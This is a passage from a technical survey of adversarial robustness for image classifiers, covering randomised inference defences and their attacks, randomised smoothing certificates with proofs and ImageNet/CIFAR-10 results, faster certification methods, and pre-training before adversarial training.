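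*Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested random input noise at prediction time, mostly on networks that had gone through adversarial training with random noise in their weights. The defence classifies several noisy copies of the input and combines the answers by taking the most frequent label, giving some credit to each copy's lower-ranked classes, or averaging the class probabilities. Averaging is the easiest for an attacker to exploit, because an attack that fails to change a copy's label still raises the probability of a wrong class.

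The best result was 60.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-20, which the paper reports as 11.7% better than earlier work. The gain comes from sampling combined with noise in the weights and further training for the smoothed classifier. Sampling did matter. One network, after further training against a long PGD attack, was clearly worse than the others when it classified a single copy. With smoothing, it became the most accurate under attack but lost some ordinary accuracy.

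The attacks leave more doubt. The main comparisons used PGD, transfer attacks and a black-box method called NAttack. A majority vote has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the attacker must instead target either one noisy copy or an average of probabilities. The paper defines an attack on the average, called expectation PGD, and uses it for adversarial training, but the 60.4% is accuracy under PGD. Given the results on random resizing, that figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

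*Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) provides a cleaner comparison for black-box attacks. It took networks with ordinary adversarial training, added noise only at prediction time, and averaged over 20 runs. Accuracy under attack rose from 97.40% to 97.90% on MNIST and from 66.52% to 67.65% on CIFAR-10. The paper limits its claim to attackers without the parameters because noisy gradients had already given a false sense of security against white-box attacks. The gain of about one point is probably a better guide to what sampling alone adds than the 15 points in the competition, where the score averaged over many weak attacks.

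### More randomness

A single kind of transformation could be too easy to average over, so a natural response was to use many. Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms in 2019. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the defence applies a random set of transformations in a random order, with random settings. The ten groups of transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. The original tests, on ImageNet, included an attack that combined expectation over transformation with BPDA. The defence apparently withstood this attack, which had defeated its predecessors.

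Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the BPDA attack used to test the defence was ineffective, so the test had probably overestimated the defence's robustness. BPDA works well only if its approximation closely matches the real transformation. A swirl or a zoom moves pixels, and errors in the approximation can build up over a chain of transformations. Averaging over random draws does not remove these errors, because they recur in every draw.

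Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could, selecting the transformations deliberately and tuning their settings by Bayesian optimisation (an automated search that uses past trials to choose the next). It was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When they adversarially trained the same defence with their new attack, its robustness rose by a large margin. Because this gain is over random transformations without adversarial training, it is better evidence for the training than for the transformations.

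### Whether tolerance cancels protection

Gao and colleagues (2022) give a general reason for these failures in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. A defender trains the network to tolerate the transformations so that it classifies transformed images correctly. Gao and colleagues argue that as the network learns this tolerance, the randomness stops protecting it.

A short derivation supports the core of the argument. Let F(z) be the label that the network gives to an image z, and suppose that an attacker has found an x' for which F(x') is wrong. The randomised defence can be right only on draws that change the label:

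$$P_t\big[F(t(x')) = y\big] \;\le\; P_t\big[F(t(x')) \ne F(x')\big]$$

The right-hand side measures how poorly the network tolerates the transformations at x'. If training reduces this to zero, an ordinary attack on the network also defeats the randomised defence, and the attacker doesn't need expectation over transformation.

The experiments of Xie and colleagues fit this account well. In one, an image could take four positions within a frame one pixel wider and taller. The attacker computed Carlini-Wagner examples on three of the positions, and the defender always used the fourth. Inception v3 had 0.8% accuracy on the three positions and 70.2% on the fourth. This defence involved no randomness, so its protection came entirely from the network's sensitivity to a one-pixel shift.

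In the same experiments, Inception v3 with random resizing and padding misclassified 2.7% of ordinary images. The added layers also restored the correct label for 98.3% of the examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack that seeks a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. A network can therefore tolerate a transformation of ordinary images but not of adversarial ones. The inequality requires the network to tolerate the transformation of the adversarial image, and training on transformed ordinary images does not necessarily produce that tolerance.

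Evidence from networks trained with noise is more mixed. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) compared noise in training with noise at prediction time on MNIST. Robustness came mainly from the training, and noise at prediction time alone gave almost no defence. But Liu and colleagues found that accuracy under weaker attacks dropped if they trained with noise and left it out at prediction time, so the noise still helped somewhat even though their networks had learned to tolerate it. Gao's argument is better read as a trade-off than as a rule that randomness never helps a network that tolerates it.

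It also concerns only what the randomness adds. A network that tolerates noise may itself be harder to fool, in which case the defence as a whole improves while the random draws contribute less. Certified smoothing needs this tolerance to provide a guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the majority vote, not from the unpredictability of any one draw.

### Attackers who try again

Fresh randomness for every query has a further cost when the attacker can submit the same input repeatedly. Suppose that a defence stops each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It stops all of n attempts with probability

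$$0.9^{\,n}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If a random defence fails independently on 10% of tries, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after seven tries and an 88% chance after 20. A deterministic defence that always fails on the same 10% of attacked images has the same 90% accuracy when the attacker gets one try per image. After 20 tries, it still protects 90% of the images, while the random defence protects 12%.

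The calculation matters most when an attacker needs only one success and failed attempts have few consequences, as when someone keeps uploading a file until a filter accepts it. It matters less when the attacker has only one chance. The defender could derive the random draw from the input, so that an identical copy always gets the same answer, but the attacker could then change one pixel slightly to get a new draw. The same reasoning applies to defences that pick an ensemble member at random for each query or clean the image with a randomised diffusion model.

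Averaging over random draws can help or hurt the defender. If 10% of single draws go wrong, a majority vote over 30 independent draws fails less than once in ten million queries. But if the attacker finds an image that gets the same wrong label on 60% of draws, the vote fails more than four times in five. Liu and colleagues found that averaging 50 draws raised accuracy by about 8 points under weaker attacks but lowered it under the strongest, probably because most draws were then wrong and a single draw was occasionally right by luck. Expectation over transformation is designed to produce this second situation, since it searches for a change that works on most draws.

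*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can itself make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who tries repeatedly, and that defences often keep their robustness without it. The paper recommends avoiding randomness where possible, in both deployment and evaluation, and proposes a tool called Subspace Gridsweep for testing defences after their randomness has been removed. If a defence does use randomness, the paper recommends also evaluating a deterministic version. For a defence that averages over noise, one such version would use the same set of noise patterns for every input. An attacker could then compute its gradients exactly, and any robustness lost would have depended on the attacker not knowing which noise would be drawn.

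## Randomised smoothing and its guarantee, 2018 to 2019

In 2017, Cao and Gong classified many noisy copies of an input and returned the most common label, but they had no proof that an attacker could not change the result. Such a proof exists if the noise is Gaussian. Randomised smoothing combines a majority vote over Gaussian noise with a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including expectation over transformation, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the noise distribution.

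The method starts from any classifier f, known as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when noise η is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise shifts each pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An attacker who changes the image by δ only moves the centre of the distribution of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the frequencies of f's labels can change only slightly, however erratic f is. Three proofs in 2018 and 2019 gave increasingly tight limits on that change.

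### From differential privacy to a tight bound

Let A be the most likely label under noise, with probability at least p_A, and let every other label have probability at most p_B. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof in 2018, under the name PixelDP. They borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results from a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of the results. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the argument. For any label c,

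$$P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big) \le e^{\beta}\,P\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)=c\big)+\gamma$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The numbers β and γ limit how far a probability can move, and a longer δ or weaker noise makes them larger. After the attack, A therefore has probability at least (p_A − γ)e^(−β), and any other label has at most e^β p_B + γ. Label A stays ahead if

$$p_A > e^{2\beta}p_B + \gamma\,(1+e^{\beta})$$

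The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ for which some permitted β and γ satisfy this condition. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.20.

Bai Li and colleagues improved on this, also in 2018, by using Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are δ apart, the divergence of order λ is exactly λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), and applying f to both clouds cannot increase it. The team worked out how large the divergence between two label distributions must be before the most likely label can change. This replaced the approximate inequality from differential privacy with an exact measure of the shift. The bound was still somewhat loose because a single divergence does not fully describe how two distributions differ, so it allowed for changes in the label frequencies that no classifier could produce.

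Cohen and colleagues removed the slack by finding the worst possible classifier directly. Their theorem guarantees that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For the same σ and probabilities as before, R is 0.64, which is more than three times the radius from differential privacy and moderately larger than the radius from Rényi divergence. The theorem depends on f only through the two probabilities, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

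### The proof

Suppose first that there are only two labels. We know only that f returns A with probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on x. The worst classifier with this property is the one that returns A least often when the noise is centred on x + δ.

A classifier of this kind amounts to a region of input space that it labels A. The region must have probability p_A under the original noise and as little as possible under the shifted noise. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from the theory of hypothesis testing, identifies the best choice for the attacker: fill the region with the points z where the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is lowest. For two Gaussians, this ratio is

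$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves A with probability

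$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the theorem for two labels. With more labels, by the same reasoning, every label other than A has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) after the shift, so A remains the most probable label as long as ‖δ‖ < R.

The bound is tight because, for any δ longer than R, some base classifier has the stated p_A and p_B but its smoothed version does not assign label A to x + δ. Extending the radius therefore requires more information about f. The certificate covers exactly an ℓ2 ball, and the ℓ∞ certificate that follows from it becomes much weaker as the number of pixels grows.

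Although the radius is tight in this sense, an attack just outside it may fail. The attack will succeed if the base classifier is linear with two labels, but other classifiers can be far more robust than their certificates guarantee. Suppose the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.52 and 0.52 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, B has probability 0.4, and its probability is lower at every other x. The smoothed classifier therefore always returns A, yet the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.25 at x = 0.

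Rose and Oprea (2026) return to the older approach to handle more complicated noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* considers attackers who corrupt training data as well as test inputs. The defence randomly selects training examples and adds noise to them, which makes the density ratio too complicated for the Neyman–Pearson argument. Rose and Oprea instead use divergences, including Rényi divergence, which let them bound each source of randomness separately and combine the results.

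### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can compute the probabilities in the theorem exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples, using one procedure to predict a label and another to certify it. Each procedure is allowed to fail with probability at most α, normally 0.001.

The prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common labels. It returns the leading label if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. For example, if α = 0.001 and 100 copies are divided between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 of them. The chance of returning a label other than g(x) is at most α.

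Certification needs an estimate of p_A as well as a label, and takes four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate for A.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set, usually 100,000, and count how many copies receive the candidate label.
3. Compute from this count a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound as p_A. Otherwise abstain.

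The procedure draws fresh samples because a label may have led the first count partly by luck, and reusing those samples would then overestimate its probability. If the first count selects the wrong label, that label will usually fail the test in step 4, and the procedure will abstain. The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the smallest value of p_A that would produce a count at least this high with probability α.

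The formula in step 4 follows from setting p_B = 1 − p_A, the highest probability any other class can have. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining probability tends to go to a single class, so this cautious choice usually reduces the radius only slightly. The reduction is larger when the remaining probability is spread over several classes. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 using the default p_B of 0.1, but it would be 0.83 if the strongest other class were known to have a probability of at most 0.02. The table shows how the radius depends on the lower bound when σ = 0.5.

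| Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none (abstains) |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 samples agree) | 1.91 |

A lower bound of 0.9 takes roughly 90,300 agreeing samples out of 100,000. The last row is a ceiling. Even if f gave label A to every possible input, n agreeing samples would only show that p_A is at least α^(1/n), so

$$R \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

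This limit rises slowly with n. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.75 for 100 samples, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Certifying a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million samples.

The failure probability α applies to each input separately, so for a test set of 10,000 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues therefore report "approximate certified accuracy", the share of images for which the procedure returns the correct label and certifies at least the stated radius. Correcting for possible false certificates made a negligible difference on ImageNet.

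An attacker can still exploit the fact that a real system takes a finite number of samples, while the certificate covers g, the vote with unlimited samples. Within the certified radius the attacker cannot make another label win that vote, but they may be able to bring it close to a tie, so that prediction often abstains. This matters where abstaining is harmful. A variant of the theorem could require A to win by a margin, but the certified radius would then be smaller.

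### Results on ImageNet and the choice of σ

Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on noisy ImageNet images and tried to certify 500 images. With σ = 0.25, they certified the correct label for 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (127/255), and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%. With 500 images, the sampling error on the 49% is about plus or minus four percentage points. No method other than smoothing had produced certificates for full-resolution ImageNet.

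The radius is small for images of this size. An attacker would use all of it by changing 1,000 pixel values by about 4/255 each. If the attacker changed all 150,528 values equally, each could change by only a third of 1/255, which is a twelfth of the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet.

The next table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified at each radius. A radius of 0 means accuracy on unaltered images.

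| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the ceiling on R, which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 samples. More noise raises the ceiling because R is proportional to σ for a given p_A. But more noise hides more of the picture, so p_A falls and the classifier makes more mistakes. The defender must choose between certifying many images at a small radius and fewer at a large one. The classifier that reaches 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 has an ordinary accuracy ten points lower than the one with σ = 0.25.

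On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 43%, with 66% accuracy on unaltered images. A smoothed 110-layer network outperformed the strongest earlier certified defence in the comparison at every radius. That defence used a much smaller network, but a smoothed network with the same small architecture also outperformed it at all but the smallest radii.

These results depend on training f with noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius certifiable at that noise level. The noisy images look very different from ordinary photographs, and a network not trained on them is unlikely to classify them correctly. Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to every training image. Certified accuracy fell when the noise level in training differed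 from the level at test time, and too little training noise did more harm than too much.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of noise training. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0, smoothing certified 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images with noise training and 8.4% without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%. The theorem applies to any classifier, but it certifies almost nothing for most classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Later work has obtained larger certificates by using adversarially trained classifiers, pre-trained classifiers or ensembles as the base classifier.

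### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one image on a consumer graphics card took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over two months. Predicting a class without certifying a radius was much faster. With 100 samples, prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of images, most of which the smoothed classifier g would have misclassified.

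One way to reduce computing time is to speed up each pass through the network by removing some of its parameters or storing them less precisely. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, point out that this changes the model, so guarantees for the original model may no longer hold. Incremental certification addresses this by reusing information from the original model's certification to certify the modified one.

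The other way is to take fewer samples, since many decisions don't need 100,000. A user who wants to know whether a chosen radius r holds only needs to determine whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ), and this is often clear early. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every sample gives many chances for a false result, so the total failure probability can exceed α. Miklós Horváth and colleagues checked the bound at up to four fixed points, after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 120,000 samples, and allowed a failure probability of α/4 at each.

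Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the fixed points with confidence sequences. These give a new interval for p_A after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α all the intervals contain the true value. One construction uses an imaginary betting game for each possible value of p_A, with odds that are fair if that value is correct. The player starts with one unit of money and, in a fair game, has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. The procedure therefore rules out any value for which the player reaches that amount.

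For CIFAR-10, this took an average of 531 samples per image at a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 at a radius of 2, compared with 1,976 and 4,623 for the method of Horváth and colleagues. The reduction applies only to a radius chosen in advance, since finding the largest certifiable radius still needs many samples. Images whose p_A is close to the threshold also take much longer than average.

Voráček also improved the bound for a fixed number of samples. The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative because a count from n samples can take only n + 1 values, so the actual failure probability is often below α. Randomising the bound makes the failure probability exactly α, and no other valid bound is tighter. The gain is largest when nearly all the samples agree, where the ordinary bound causes certified accuracy to drop suddenly to zero.

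In Lin and colleagues' own comparison with noise-trained networks, the betting method reduced the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, with almost the same certified accuracy. The guarantee still holds because the method changes only the number of samples taken.

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-bridged smoothing, which estimates class probabilities under noise without sampling the network. It computes the network's final features for the unaltered image and approximates their response to noise as linear. It also approximates the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, so that the class scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The method then replaces the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for sets of probabilities that add up to one. Sampling from the Dirichlet takes little compute,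 so the method draws 100,000 samples, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and puts the lower bound into the formula for R.

This took 10.8 seconds per image on ImageNet and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, although their networks were not trained with noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 67.0% at a radius of 0 and 58.2% at 0.5. They describe the certificates as statistically sound.

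That claim is doubtful. Cohen's theorem needs a lower bound on the probability that the real network returns A under noise, whereas the new method bounds a probability under the Dirichlet substitute. The method's confidence level covers the sampling error but not the error of the approximations. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the class scores vary little under noise. However, the proof does not cover the linear approximation of the network, and the calculation of R accounts for neither error.

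Their own comparison suggests that the error is large. At a radius of 0, both methods certify an image when they place p_A above one half. Ordinary sampling certified 0.4% of ImageNet images with the correct label when the network had no noise training, and Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 67.0%. If both figures refer to the same network, nearly all of the new certificates apply to the substitute, not to the smoothed network that an attacker would face.

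## Pre-training before adversarial training, 2019 to 2021

In 2018, pre-training seemed to save time without adding accuracy, which made it look like an unlikely way to improve a defence. Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks that started from random parameters, on tasks such as locating objects in photographs. The pre-trained networks learned faster, but the others caught up if they trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the target data.

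Longer training did not close the gap between adversarially trained networks' robustness on training images and on test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all its training images correctly under PGD attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so the problem was mainly with robustness. The gap was small on MNIST, where robust accuracy reached around 90%. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few to train a standard network robustly.

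### Why robustness can require more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a shortage can occur even in a very simple model. An example is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The vector θ is unknown and has norm √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1. The noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4). A learner can average n labelled examples into w = (1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ and classify a new input x by the sign of w·x. When d is large, each entry of an input is mostly noise, but the entries together carry enough information about the label that a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy.

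An ℓ∞ attacker can move every entry by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Since each entry of w has an error of about σ/√n, a rough comparison is

$$\text{score without attack} \approx d, \qquad \text{reduction by the attack} \lesssim \varepsilon\, d\,\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)$$

The errors in w largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can exploit all of them at once. For a fixed ε and n = 1, the reduction eventually exceeds the score as d grows, because σ grows with d. The learner needs n to be at least a small multiple of ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

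This requirement applies to every learning algorithm. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm has a robust error close to one half, about the same as always returning one label. The proof constructs an attack. After n examples, the learner's best prediction is that new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred on some point m and on −m. If n is small, every entry of m is likely to be below ε in absolute value, so the attacker can subtract m from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, which makes the two distributions identical.

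The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy depends on the data. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1, and rounding each entry to the nearer value removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that networks needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The theorem shows that a data shortage can cause a large gap in robustness. The experiments make this a plausible explanation for the gap on photographs, but they don't exclude other causes.

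Much of the extra data does not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. In their proof, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and a second classifier averages the results. The wrong predictions partly cancel the right ones, but the average still points towards θ if enough predictions are right.

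They applied the same idea to CIFAR-10, using a network with standard training to label 500,000 additional images. They then trained a second network on all the images with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the class probabilities under attack. Robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Standard training on the same enlarged dataset produced 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

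On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues could compare guessed labels with real ones. Robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 was 75.3% with the core training set alone, 86.0% with 531,000 extra images and guessed labels, and 86.4% with the same images and their real labels. The extra images have to resemble those in the target task. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select images that looked like the ten classes from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Later work used synthetic images for the same purpose.

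### Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested whether pre-training on images from a different task could improve robustness. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and adversarially trained a wide residual network to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs (passes through the training set) at a low learning rate. For comparison, they adversarially trained a network from random parameters for 100 epochs.

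All attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from random parameters | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pre-training, then tuning the last layer | – | 46.6 | – | 26.1 |
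| Adversarial pre-training, then tuning the whole network | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. This partly resolved the puzzle of 2018, because pre-training would again have seemed useless if it had been judged by ordinary accuracy alone.

Even when all parameters outside the last layer were fixed at their ImageNet values, the network was slightly more robust than one trained adversarially on the target images throughout. The features learned on ImageNet must therefore have stayed fairly stable under attack on different images.

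Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether pre-training helped only because the network had already seen CIFAR-10's subjects. They removed 153 related ImageNet classes, including many dog breeds, and repeated the procedure with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

The choice of attack during pre-training mattered much more. Pre-training without an attack, or with a targeted attack, did not make models substantially more robust. Untargeted attacks are harder to resist because they can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific one. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had mostly used targeted attacks.

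Stronger attacks lowered the model's accuracy but did not eliminate the gain from pre-training. PGD with 100 steps gave 57.2% on CIFAR-10. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts gave 52.9%, but it used only 1,000 images, so the sampling error is about three points either way. RobustBench later listed the model at 54.92% under AutoAttack, still almost 11 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. These were white-box attacks on the finished model, so access to the public pre-trained parameters would give an attacker no essential new information.

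### How much of the gain comes from pre-training

Some of the 11.6-point gain probably came from weaknesses in the baseline, an adversarial training recipe from 2017. In results listed by Carmon and colleagues, the pre-trained model beat TRADES, which used only CIFAR-10, by 1.6 to 2.3 points under three versions of PGD. Pre-training might have added more if Hendrycks and colleagues had combined it with TRADES, but a defender in 2019 could have obtained most of the improvement by switching to the TRADES loss function.

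The short tuning phase is another possible explanation. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, observed that robust accuracy on test images peaks early in adversarial training and then declines, while on training images it continues to rise. They first gave a network standard training on CIFAR-10, then trained it adversarially for ten epochs. The learning rate started low, rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly, which left little time for overfitting. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.7%, about six points above the 2017 baseline, without outside images.

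Hendrycks and colleagues reached 57.4% with the same architecture, budget and number of attack steps. The 5.7-point difference is a better rough estimate of the gain from adversarial pre-training on ImageNet than the original 11.6 points, although the tuning schedules also differed.

Jeddi and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that pre-training without an attack gives little robustness, probably because the amount of adversarial tuning differed. Five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 may be enough to adapt robust features but not to create them. A longer or more forceful tuning phase can create them, so it matters less whether the pre-training was adversarial.

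### Pre-training without labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested self-supervised pre-training, in which the training task comes from the images themselves and needs no human labels, using three tasks. In Selfie, the network chooses which patch fits a hidden part of the image. In Rotation, it identifies how far the image has been turned, in steps of 90 degrees. In Jigsaw, it finds the order in which the pieces were shuffled. In the adversarial versions of these tasks, PGD perturbs the images to make the network fail.

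Pre-training and tuning both used the CIFAR-10 training images, so none of the gain came from new data. The final classifier took its first three blocks of layers from the pre-trained network, and its remaining layers started from random parameters. The next table shows percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Pre-training | Tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all layers | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
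| Ordinary | Adversarial, all layers | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all layers | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, new layers only | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, new layers only | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ordinary pre-training with Selfie gave a gain of 3.20 points, compared with the 3.83 points from adversarial pre-training that Chen and colleagues emphasise. With the other two tasks, ordinary pre-training did better than adversarial pre-training. These results give almost no reason to spend computation on attacks during pre-training if the whole network is adversarially tuned afterwards. Increasing the pre-training set from 30,000 to 150,000 images raised robust accuracy by only 0.97 points.

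The three tasks produced networks with somewhat different weaknesses. PGD examples computed on the Selfie network fooled it 49% of the time and each of the other two networks 39% of the time. At least 14% fooled one of the other two but not both. Chen and colleagues used this diversity in two ways.

One was to pre-train a single network on all three tasks at once. Without further changes, this led to 49.53% robust accuracy, which was worse than Selfie alone. They then added a term based on the gradients of the three task losses with respect to the input:

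$$g = \log\det(G^{T}G)$$

The columns of G are the three gradients, each scaled to length one. The term reaches its maximum of zero when the gradients are at right angles, so a perturbation aimed at one task does little to the others. With this term, robust accuracy rose to 52.22%, 1.17 points above the best single task, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3.02 points to 83.00%.

The other way was to tune three separate networks and average their predictions. This worked better, with 54.64% robust accuracy and 86.04% ordinary accuracy, but prediction takes three times the computation. Chen and colleagues tested both ensembles only with PGD, so their robust accuracy figures are upper bounds.

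Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, ran a stricter test, using AutoAttack on a smaller network, ResNet-18, after adversarial tuning of all its layers. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.19% for adversarial training with labels throughout, 48.13% with Chen and colleagues' pre-training on three tasks, and 49.77% with Fan and colleagues' own method, AdvCL. Self-supervised pre-training therefore raised robustness by roughly two to four percentage points under a strong attack.

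### Whether robustness survives ordinary tuning

The last row of Chen and colleagues' results shows that tuning all layers of a pre-trained network without adversarial training reduced robust accuracy to zero for every task. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to between 93% and 95%, about the same as for a network trained without adversarial examples. The ordinary loss does not penalise features that change under attack, so tuning can replace stable features with fragile ones that classify unaltered images better. This makes public pre-trained networks less useful, because people cannot adapt them to their own tasks this way and keep them robust.

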